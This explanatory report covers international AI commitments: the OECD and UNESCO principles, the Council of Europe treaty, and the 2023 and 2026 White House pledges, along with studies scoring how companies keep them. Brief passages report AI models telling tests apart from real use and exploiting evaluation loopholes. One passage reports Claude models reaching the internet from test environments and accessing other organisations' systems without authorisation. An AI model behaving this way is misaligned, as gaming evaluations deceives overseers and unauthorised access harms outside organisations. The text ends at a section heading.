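# International commitments on safe and reliable AI by states and companies

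## What an international AI commitment is and how one can be checked

International commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are public promises by states and companies about how they will build, sell, use or supervise AI systems. In 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, made an important early commitment by adopting a set of AI principles. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation in 2021. In 2023 companies made pledges to the White House, and the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies issued a code of conduct. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty for signature in 2024, and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026.

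Few of these texts have legal force. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations provided guidance on the report.

### Four kinds of instrument

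A text's wording is a poor guide to whether it is binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of 101 governance texts, found mandatory language in non-binding documents. Who made the promise and to whom is a better guide.

| Instrument | Example | Whom it binds, and in what sense | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles and declarations by states | OECD AI principles | Governments, politically | Criticism at home and from other governments |
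| Codes written by states for companies | G7 code of conduct | Nobody, until a company says it will follow the code | Bad publicity |
| Pledges by companies to governments | White House commitments of 2023 | The companies that signed, by their word | Bad publicity, and perhaps a government that turns to regulation |
| Treaties | Council of Europe AI convention | States that have ratified, under international law, once the treaty is in force | Claims by other parties, and whatever procedure the treaty contains |

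The OECD and UNESCO texts address governments. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that neither is directed at technology companies, although UNESCO's also offers them "ethical guidance". The texts that are addressed to companies have no legal force. Only treaties do, and they place their duties on states, so a state that joins one must normally use its own laws to impose duties on the companies on its territory.

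Other laws may still apply to a voluntary commitment. If a company falsely tells the public that it tests every model before release, a consumer-protection agency may be able to pursue it for deception. But the agency would be enforcing the law on false statements, not the commitment itself, and a company can avoid breaking that law by wording its promise loosely or withdrawing it publicly.

Lawyers call the first three kinds soft law, meaning written norms that states or companies accept without a legal obligation to follow them. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) describe a spectrum from full treaties to purely political positions, and they use SALT II, an arms-control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, to show how hard it is to divide. President Carter signed the treaty in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In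 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not ratify the treaty either, but promised to respect its limits as long as the Soviets did. Both sides kept to the limits for several years, so a promise without legal force can evidently hold between rivals. It helped that each side could count many of the other's launchers by satellite, but nobody can observe a company's safety tests that way.

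### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state joins a treaty in steps. Where a treaty requires ratification, signature alone does not bind the state to the treaty's obligations. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process and creates a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. Those obligations start only at entry into force, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines as the moment when a treaty becomes legally binding. Treaties usually require a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force.

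The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's own member states. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026. The Dutch government's online register entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the European Union signed on 5 September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026. The column for entry into force was still empty after Albania signed in June. Canada and Japan had signed in February 2025 but had no ratification date. The number of signatories is therefore a bad measure of how many states have accepted a duty.

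### Promising an effort and promising a result

International lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. The International Court of Justice discussed both in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state with an obligation of conduct to prevent harm must use all means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed whatever the circumstances. This standard is called due diligence. The Court said its elements include appropriate measures that take account of science and international standards, risk assessments, and notice to other states where appropriate. How much a state must do depends on its capabilities and the character of the risk. The Court added that the distinction between the two kinds of obligation is not always strict, and that obligations of conduct are not inherently less demanding.

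AI commitments include promises of effort and promises of results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, quotes a passage of the 2023 pledges in which companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to working to manage the risks of AI. This is a promise of effort, and the passage doesn't specify how much effort is enough. Elsewhere the companies promised bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Such a result is easier to verify because anyone can see whether a bounty exists, but this also gives drafters who want to look successful a motive to promise results only in small matters.

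### Safe and reliable

Commitment texts often use "safe" and "reliable" together without defining either. A system is reliable if it consistently works as intended under the conditions in which people use it. It is safe if the harm it may do stays within limits that the people exposed to it could accept.

An AI tool that most buyers would call reliable can still be dangerous for some patients. Suppose a hospital uses one to rank 10,000 emergency patients by urgency, and it is right about 9,700 of them, month after month. Suppose 500 of the patients are over 85, an age at which a heart attack often comes without chest pain, and 200 of the 300 errors fall on them. The tool then misjudges 40 percent of the patients over 85, sending them to the waiting room when they need a doctor at once, but only about 1 percent of everyone else. A developer that had promised only a high average would have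 kept its word. A tool that crashes twice a day is unreliable, but it may hurt nobody if it hands every patient to a nurse when it crashes.

Safety and reliability can conflict in general-purpose models, because a more reliable model can be more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues classify reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions, and treat malicious use as a separate category of risk. They report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

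### Ways of checking, from weakest to strongest

Checking a commitment means comparing it with evidence, and the methods differ mostly in who controls the evidence. In self-reporting, the state or company that made the commitment controls all of it, answering a questionnaire or publishing an account of its own conduct. Readers learn which policies exist on paper and can later hold the state or company to what it said, but they cannot detect what it left out. Public health has long experience with self-reporting. Under the International Health Regulations, states assess their own readiness for epidemics every year, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely challenge these reports as open to manipulation.

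Peer review lets other states or companies question the report. Peers know the subject and notice evasive answers, but they depend largely on what the host shows them. They also have a reason to be gentle, because they will be reviewed in turn. The health regime tried external evaluations and then a pilot of peer review to make up for weak self-reports, but both are voluntary, so a government with much to hide can decline them.

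Outsiders can also score what a company has published. Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the public documents of 16 companies for evidence on each. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A 1 meant that the documents were sufficient to show that the company had kept that part of the promise. A 0 meant only that the team had found no such evidence, so a company that had acted but published nothing about it would score the same as one that had not acted. Companies may have good reason not to publish some details. Explaining how they guard their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model, may help the thief. A 1 can also mislead, because companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for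 the promise to label such output. The method takes few resources, can be repeated by others, and is good at showing where companies have published no evidence.

Governments can test a model directly instead of relying on the developer's documents. An AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can measure what a model is able to do and how easily its safeguards fail. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for such testing. Where the arrangement is voluntary, the company decides what testers see and for how long. Testing a model also does not cover the company's own practices, such as its security and its handling of customer complaints. A newer problem, described by Bengio and colleagues, is that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities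 could go undetected before release.

An independent auditor, a body outside the company's control, can examine the organisation as well as the model. It can read internal records, interview staff, and find out whether managers held back a release when the company's own policy required it. It can also inspect the security of model weights in confidence, which is difficult to score publicly. But an auditor cannot certify that a company "manages risk" until someone has written a standard for it, and a company that picks and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one.

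A regulator or court with the necessary legal powers can demand documents and question witnesses to find what a company wants to hide, and it can impose penalties. But it can act only within its jurisdiction and where a law applies, and it often acts after an accident has happened. A voluntary commitment, by definition, has no such body to enforce it.

Other fields have chosen how to check compliance according to who loses from a breach. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives three examples. In trade, a member that loses from another's breach can bring a claim. In human rights, no other state loses directly, so the system relies on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. In disarmament, every state has a stake in each one's compliance, so independent inspection makes sense. By that logic, AI risks that cross borders call for something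 like inspection, but in practice AI commitments have relied on the tools used in human rights, mainly reporting.

### The case for soft law and the case against it

The practical case for soft law starts with the faults of treaties. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which praises the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, acknowledges that treaty negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable text, and that they cost a great deal long before they yield any benefit. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the legal scholar Gary Marchant recalls colleagues insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law is quicker to write and easier to drop if it fails, and it can apply across borders without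 waiting for legislatures.

Guzman and Meyer argue that states may choose soft law to limit the losses from breaches. When a firm breaks a contract, the damages it pays go to the other firm. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation or suffers retaliation, and nobody gains an equal amount. Heavier penalties deter more breaches but destroy more value when breaches still happen, so states that expect some breaches may rationally prefer the lighter penalties of soft law. States may also doubt that today's rule will suit future conditions, and soft law makes it easier to depart from a bad rule and bring others along. AI commitments can need this flexibility. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than the industry frontier that month, but by September the scope had changed to models more powerful than each company's own best.

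Critics object to that ease of revision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies design their own commitments, select the criteria for judging them and revise them alone, and that when one company weakens its standards, the market pushes others to follow. Without a way to check, outsiders cannot tell an honest update from a retreat. Commitments also often carry no penalty. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez catalogued 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, and only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

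Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can create the illusion that a company has taken significant steps when it has changed nothing, a risk that *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) calls "symbolic compliance". Evidence from outside AI supports this worry. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* of health workers asked informants in four rich countries about the voluntary code four years after its adoption, and most knew of no significant change in policy or regulation that had come directly from it.

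Marchant proposes indirect enforcement. Leading journals refuse stem-cell papers from researchers who ignore the agreed standards, insurers can decline to cover firms that disregard a code, and courts may hold a company liable for harm caused by failing to follow an established norm. He admits that enforcement is harder for AI because some guidelines would reduce profits.

Soft law also sometimes leads to binding rules, as its defenders say, but it does not always do so. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study of the rules states have made for Antarctica, found 19 direct links between binding and non-binding decisions since 1995, none of which involved a non-binding arrangement becoming binding. Non-binding decisions may have influenced binding ones in less visible ways, and Antarctica is an unusual case.

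Making a commitment legally binding does not guarantee that it will work, either. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a systematic review, found exceptions only for trade and finance treaties and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. The Global Strategy Lab's announcement of the review, *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research*, lists complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms among the other designs examined, but these were not associated with better results. These findings are correlations, and states may accept enforcement mainly where they already want to cooperate, as they often do in trade. Still, they weaken the common assumption that an AI treaty would succeed where pledges fail. A treaty that nobody enforces may do little better than a pledge, and its legal form matters less than whether anyone can detect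 and penalize a breach.

### Five questions for any commitment

1. Who promised, and to whom?
2. What exactly did they promise: an effort or a result, and safety for whom?
3. Who checks, and who controls the evidence?
4. What happens on a breach?
5. What did people find when they looked?

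## The OECD and UNESCO principles and the ordinary company

Most companies that use AI, such as banks, hospitals, shops and power companies, buy it from someone else and will never train a large model of their own. The governments that made the two oldest broad commitments, the OECD and UNESCO principles, wanted to reach these companies too. Companies would have to do much of the work of carrying out what the governments had promised.

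### What the governments promised

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved in AI and five recommendations for government policy. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, a system should "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" throughout its life, whether in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. Because the principle covers foreseeable misuse, a firm that sells a homework helper cannot answer a complaint by saying that the product was only for homework when it can predict that some pupils will ask it about self-harm.

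The Recommendation does not define "unreasonable" safety risks. The OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers readers to existing consumer-protection laws, which already identify such risks, and notes that governments must determine how far those laws apply to AI. The same chatbot could therefore satisfy the principle in one country and fail it in another.

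The OECD has revised its Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same definition, which may be the Recommendation's most tangible effect on companies so far. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. Other additions cover uses outside a system's intended purpose, misinformation, and cooperation between companies, their suppliers and their users in managing risk. The part on suppliers is probably the most useful to an ordinary company, since it gets most of its AI from them.

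Qualifications such as "as appropriate" and "consistent with the state of the art" turn most of these sentences into promises of effort, even though many read like promises of a result. The OECD expects governments that adhere to its recommendations to "do their best".

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) sets a higher bar. It classes unwanted harms as safety risks and calls for preventing and eliminating them throughout a system's life, which nobody can fully achieve with a system of any complexity. Its limits on use are more practical. AI should go no further than a legitimate aim requires, and a human should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or a life is at stake. Nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, the rating of people by their general behaviour. It is far easier for a journalist to find out whether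 a city scores its residents than to determine whether a risk is unreasonable.

The OECD has 38 member states. Those states, the non-members that have joined and the European Union make up the 47 adherents to its AI principles, according to *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, also welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text, a weaker step than adhering to it. UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on behalf of all its members, then 193 countries, so no government had to sign it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the number as 194. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026. The country is home to several leading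 AI developers and would remain a member of the OECD.

### Checks on governments

The OECD has completed one full review of its principles, in 2024. According to its summary, governments are implementing the Recommendation, which is a useful reference for national policy and remains "fully relevant", though some provisions needed updating. Government delegates make up the committee that prepared the review, and the published summary does not name any government that fell short. The review also reported what governments regarded as the main risks of advanced AI (OECD, 2024), which helps with planning but does not show whether anyone has kept their commitments. The next review is due by May 2029, and later ones may be ten years apart, although the OECD's first definition of AI lasted only four years.

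Between reviews, the OECD keeps an online database in which governments report their own AI policies and OECD analysts update the entries.

UNESCO's main tool is the readiness assessment, a study of whether a country has the laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to govern AI. Chile was the first country to finish one. A Chilean consultancy hired by UNESCO carried it out with the government in four phases over less than a year, according to the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, a regional AI index. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) reports that India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. UNESCO launched the report jointly with the Indian technology ministry, which is part of the government being assessed.

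The ITU reports that by 2025 UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries on these assessments, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO say more than 70 countries are implementing the Recommendation. Both figures include countries that are still working, so neither is a count of finished assessments.

The findings mostly concern capacity. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), an entry in its policy database, notes that Cambodia was working on data-protection and cybersecurity laws but had no final AI strategy and somewhat fragmented institutions. A government can use these findings, but a country could have a strategy, a data-protection law and a capable ministry while its hospitals bought diagnostic tools that nobody had tested.

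UNESCO's constitution also requires members to report what they have done about its recommendations, but this too is self-reporting. There is still some sign that the Recommendation has influenced policy. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO list Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Mauritius as countries whose national AI or digital strategies drew on it. However, UNESCO has an interest in showing that its Recommendation is influential, and a national strategy does not necessarily impose duties on companies.

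### From governments to companies

Nearly seven years after adopting its principles, the OECD gave companies detailed instructions in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026). Two OECD committees approved the guidance on 26 January. *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (Petterson, 2026) gives 19 February as the publication date. The OECD says that all its members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance.

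Due diligence here means a continuing process by which a company looks for harm that it might do, or have a part in, and deals with it. The guidance divides the process into six steps:

1. Put responsible conduct into company policy and management.
2. Identify and assess harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell people what the company has done.
6. Repair harm where appropriate.

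The guidance covers suppliers of data, computing power and money, companies that develop or operate AI, and companies in any sector that use it. It is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law. The guidance allows small firms to do less than large ones, and firms whose AI poses no significant risk to give priority to other problems.

A company's responsibilities depend on its part in the harm. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a firm buys an AI surveillance system, uses it to monitor warehouse workers, and dismisses those it believes are organising a union. The seller contributed to the harm because it designed a product that was likely to be abused, without sufficient safeguards, and sold it to a customer with a record of union busting. If a university instead obtained the system for a study of productivity and secretly used it on its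 own staff, the seller would not have contributed, because it could not reasonably have foreseen this. Companies that cause or contribute to harm should stop doing so and help repair it. A company connected to the harm only through a supplier or customer should use its influence on that business.

OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, considers the OECD's final guidance useful but was disappointed that it did not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD avoided tying the guidance to a fixed set of risks so that it would not become outdated. That is reasonable for a fast-changing technology, but it leaves each company to decide which harms deserve attention, and a company may not look hard for harms that would be expensive to address.

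Unions, campaign groups and affected people can complain to a National Contact Point if they think a company has ignored the guidance. These offices are run by each government that adheres to the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, the broader code on which the AI guidance is based. The office decides whether a complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers mediation and later publishes a statement on the outcome. It cannot fine a company or order it to pay compensation, and the company can refuse to take part. Still, the procedure lets an outsider bring a case against a particular company, which neither the OECD's reviews nor UNESCO's assessments allow. The new guidance should make complaints about AI easier to argue, since a complainant can now point to a specific step that the company skipped.

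Companies can use certification to show good conduct before anyone complains. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal reviews. An outside certifier checks whether the organisation meets them. The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of any particular model, and the company usually chooses and pays the certifier.

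ISO/IEC 42001 also has a gap on repairing harm, where customers might most want help. When the OECD matched its six steps to the provisions of other frameworks, it listed the standard under the first five steps but not under the sixth, which covers such repair. A company could therefore be certified and still have no good way to compensate someone harmed by its AI.

### A bank buys a credit model

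Suppose a mid-sized bank with branches in two countries and many farmers among its customers wants to buy a model that scores loan applicants. Before talking to vendors, the bank makes one senior manager responsible for the model, and the board sets limits on error. The model may wrongly refuse no more than 10 percent of good borrowers, and no large group of customers may be wrongly refused at more than twice the average rate. The OECD recommends setting thresholds for risk but supplies no figures, so a less careful bank could choose limits that any product would meet.

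Credit scoring is on the OECD's list of potentially high-risk uses, so the bank looks more closely. It asks the vendor which risks it found, what it did about them, how it measures the results, and how it would help people the model harmed. If the vendor will not answer, the bank can consult academic studies or rating services while it keeps asking. Because the bank makes the lending decision, it cannot treat a wrongful refusal as the vendor's problem alone. If it adapts the model to its own customers, it may also take on a developer's responsibilities.

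The bank then runs the model on 12,000 old loans that customers repaid in full. The model would have refused 900 of them, or 7.5 percent, which is within the board's first limit. But 350 of those refusals fall on the 1,000 farmers in the test, a rate of 35 percent, against 5 percent for everyone else. The vendor had trained the model on city employees with monthly salaries, so the model treats a farmer who is paid once a year, after the harvest, like someone who has lost a job. The vendor's accuracy figures were honest, but they did not cover borrowers like these farmers. The test is also limited because it includes nobody whom the bank turned down in the past.

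Now the bank has to prevent the harm. It sends farmers' applications to loan officers, asks the vendor to retrain the model on seasonal incomes, and adds a contract term requiring notice of every update. A mid-sized customer may lack the influence to get all this from the vendor. The OECD suggests that buyers combine their influence, as far as competition law allows, and treat leaving a supplier as a last resort. It concedes that leaving may be impossible where only a few suppliers exist.

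After launch, the bank compares refusals and defaults every month, because a model that worked in spring can go wrong when interest rates or crop prices change. It tells applicants that a model informed the decision and explains the main factors in plain words. In October the bank sees from the monthly figures that an update has brought back the old fault and that 60 farmers were wrongly refused loans. It should try to put them where they would have been without the error, by reconsidering their applications and compensating those who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. A farmer who gets no help can go to a court, an ombudsman or the National Contact Point.

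If the bank had skipped all six steps, the guidance itself would have imposed no penalty. Perhaps nobody would have noticed, since each farmer would have seen only their own refusal.

### What companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO provide the broadest recent evidence on whether companies take such steps. They examined 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, using a language model to review annual reports, policies and web pages and record a practice only where a document explicitly showed it. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

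| Practice | Share of companies showing evidence of it |
| --- | --- |
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7 percent |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40 percent |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28 percent |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4 percent |
| Adherence to a governance framework | 13 percent |
| Policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4 percent |
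| Formal register of AI models | 2.7 percent |

Companies publish evidence of strategies and committees far more often than evidence of working controls. They may have begun with what was easiest to announce, or some may have controls they never published, as with the White House scores. American bank supervisors advised banks in 2011 to keep an inventory of their models, so some banks probably have registers that the survey missed. Thomson Reuters overlooked this uncertainty when it summarised the survey as showing that 72 percent of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments".

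Even so, some of the results are hard to explain as underreporting. Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, only 28.7 percent also reported a policy on human oversight. A company that discloses that it looked for risks has little reason to hide that someone can step in when it finds one. Board oversight may also be weaker than it sounds. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite a Deloitte survey in which just 14 percent of boards regularly discussed AI.

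The sample probably makes the ordinary company look better than it is. The researchers favoured firms with a high market value and many employees, and within the sample, companies worth $50 billion or more were nearly twice as likely to have an AI strategy as those worth less than $2 billion. Small private firms, which make up most businesses, are largely missing.

Pressure from investors can get companies to announce AI principles, though this is a small step. The OECD describes a campaign that began in 2022, in which investors approached 44 large companies that had no public AI principles. The campaign helped persuade 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies that a benchmarking group was following.

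The EU AI Act seems to have more influence than either set of principles. Among companies that named a framework, 53 percent cited the Act, and nearly half of those companies operated outside the European Union. The next most common were the US standards agency's risk-management framework, at 12 percent, and the ISO/IEC standards on AI, at 10 percent. The OECD and UNESCO texts ranked lower still, so at most about 40 of the 2,972 companies cited either one. Some companies may follow the principles without knowing it, through laws and standards that borrowed from them.

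## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models made their first major promises to a government in July 2023, at the White House. Although they made the pledge to one government, it matters internationally because they sell the same models all over the world. If a developer skips a safety test, customers abroad get the untested model too. Later international texts also repeated much of the pledge. The G7 code includes a similar duty to protect model weights, and nine of the 16 companies that eventually signed at the White House also signed the commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Researchers have measured each company's compliance with the White House pledge, which they have done for few other AI pledges.

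### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks;
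2. share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a sound or an image;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, which uses are appropriate, and what safety tests found;
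7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens prepare for the technology.

The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. In 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

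The July 2023 pledge applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and its text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of existing models. It therefore did not cover the products people were using that summer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, it concerned only forthcoming models.

The July wording would have required little of a company far behind GPT-4. The September wording replaced the industry frontier with the signatory's own "current most advanced model", but "current" could refer to the day of signing or the day of release. If it means the day of signing, the pledge covers almost every model that a signatory has released lately, since even cheap ones now outperform the best models of 2023. If it means the day of release, a company could release a dozen models without testing any of them, as long as none outperformed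 its best existing model.

Companies also promised to release model weights "only when intended", but according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the announcement gave no details on how a company should decide. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant, and some cited the danger of misuse. The pledge addressed theft but not the larger disagreement over public release, even though a criminal can do the same things with downloaded weights as with stolen ones.

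### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of 30 practices in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 percent and Microsoft with 73.3 percent. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 percent, nine companies scored between 37 and 53 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent. The average was about 53 percent, although the published version's abstract gives 54 percent.

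Scores on single practices varied even more.

| Practice | Companies with evidence of it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 |
| Reporting inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Taking part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teaming for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
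| Giving trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Supporting initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its model's capabilities, which also advertises the model. Far fewer published evidence of practices that cost money or let someone delay a product.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but by its own counts 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, so the average could not exceed 21 percent.) Some secrecy is sensible, but other companies could probably reveal more without helping a thief, since Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described how they control access.

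Companies scored an average of 34.4 percent on rewards for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these low scores, since a company that offers a reward needs people to know about it to get reports. Salesforce said its existing reward programme fulfilled this promise, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

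### Turning a vague promise into questions

The seventh commitment, on risks to society, shows how much the researchers had to interpret. They turned a sentence of general aims into four yes-or-no questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children.

The word "empower" was still too vague to score, so Wang and colleagues required a company to identify such a team explicitly and to publish something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made the team's assessments part of the pre-launch process and authorised the team to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

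The question about children was harder to settle. Meta received the point because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. But end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct had the opposite effect, because the pledge offered no standard for weighing the two. They came to doubt whether such general commitments mean anything.

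The four questions also leave out parts of the commitment. Its heading mentions harmful bias and discrimination, but no question covers either, and none covers the promise to manage AI's risks proactively. More questions would have made the score more complete, but the commitment is worded so loosely that the standard would have come mostly from the researchers rather than from what the companies had agreed to.

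### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what the companies had deliberately disclosed, leaving out press reports and leaks. The scores therefore miss whatever companies did without publishing it. They can also be too high, because a company that published a good policy and then ignored it would have kept its points.

The totals also depend on how many questions covered each commitment. Seven of the 30 questions concern public reporting and three concern the security of model weights, so a company with excellent documentation but no evidence of protecting its weights could still score 90 percent. Companies without audio or image models automatically received four points for watermarking, which equals Apple's total score.

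A company's score does not show whether the pledge changed its behavior. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain this gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical guidance, or companies that already cared about safety may have been more likely to join. To isolate the effect of the pledge, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed, which the study does not include.

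Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. Commitments should state a specific goal and describe the evidence that would show a company had met it. They should also fit the company or its role in the supply chain, because it makes little sense to ask a firm that mostly doesn't develop models to guard model weights. The public should be able to verify them. Each company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each commitment, which should also help clarify what it would have done without the commitments.

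All of this is practical. In a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties to suit their platforms. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments, although the company is judging its own work.

### The accord of September 2026

The next White House pledge followed a series of security failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known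 as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, the "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The terms take up one page, with the signatures on another. They are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models in existence, and they consist of four layers:

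1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
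4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, hears from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves open whether governments should eventually write the measures into law.

The accord goes further than the 2023 pledge in one respect. The pledge's two commitments on product safety aimed to make products safe before their public release, but a model can do damage before then by breaking into someone else's computers from a test environment. Monitoring during training fills that gap. In other respects the accord is narrower. Its reported terms don't cover watermarks, rewards for finding flaws, or bias. xAI is the only new signatory, and 11 of the 16 earlier ones are missing, including Microsoft and Amazon, which had two of the six highest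 scores.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that could pursue a company for deceiving the public about its audits.

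### Self-regulation and its critics

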